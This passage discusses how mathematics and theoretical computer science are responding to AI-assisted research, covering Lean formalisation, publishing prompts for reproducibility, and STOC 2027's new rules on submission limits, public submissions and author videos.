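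Formalisation is also much harder in some fields than in others. A commenter on Fortnow's post reports that some formal proofs about Turing machines are around 1,000 times as long as the human versions. Models can write most of that text, but somebody still has to check the definitions. Waiting for Lean can delay good work. Buckmaster held back one fluid-dynamics result in September because its Lean check hadn't finished. The Leiden Declaration's "where feasible" seems more sensible than a rule without exceptions, provided anyone who makes a famous claim without a formal proof has to explain why.

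Publishing prompts raises different problems. The same prompt can give different answers, so nobody can repeat a result exactly. Boldt compares this to chemistry, where researchers describe their set-up in detail even though chance always plays a part. He suggests running the prompt several times and comparing the answers. That works only if others can use the model, and several of the biggest results of 2026 came from models that companies hadn't released. Publishing a prompt may also reveal a colleague's unpublished ideas. But even a prompt that nobody can rerun shows what the person contributed, which was the main information missing from the Navier–Stokes dispute.

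Conferences have also started to make rules. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

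Submissions have risen despite the limit, from about 800 in previous editions to 1,665 on the public list for 2027 as of November 2026. A limit per author doesn't restrict thousands of people who each submit one or two papers, and a supervisor with many students may have to leave some of them without a co-author. The limit might still have prevented an even larger increase.

The video is a more direct test, but a weak one. A model can write the script, and an author can explain a wrong proof well. Speakers who are nervous or not fluent in English may also seem to understand less than they do. A short live conversation in which a reviewer asks why a particular step is needed would be harder to fake, although holding 1,665 of them would take a lot of reviewers' time.

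Making submissions public has a clearer benefit, because people outside the committee can recognise an old result or spot a misstated problem. Martin Hairer's forgotten partial proof came to light this way. But reviewers can also see who wrote each paper and may be kinder to famous authors. Mistakes are also public, which some people will find unfair and which may persuade others to check their proofs more carefully before submitting.
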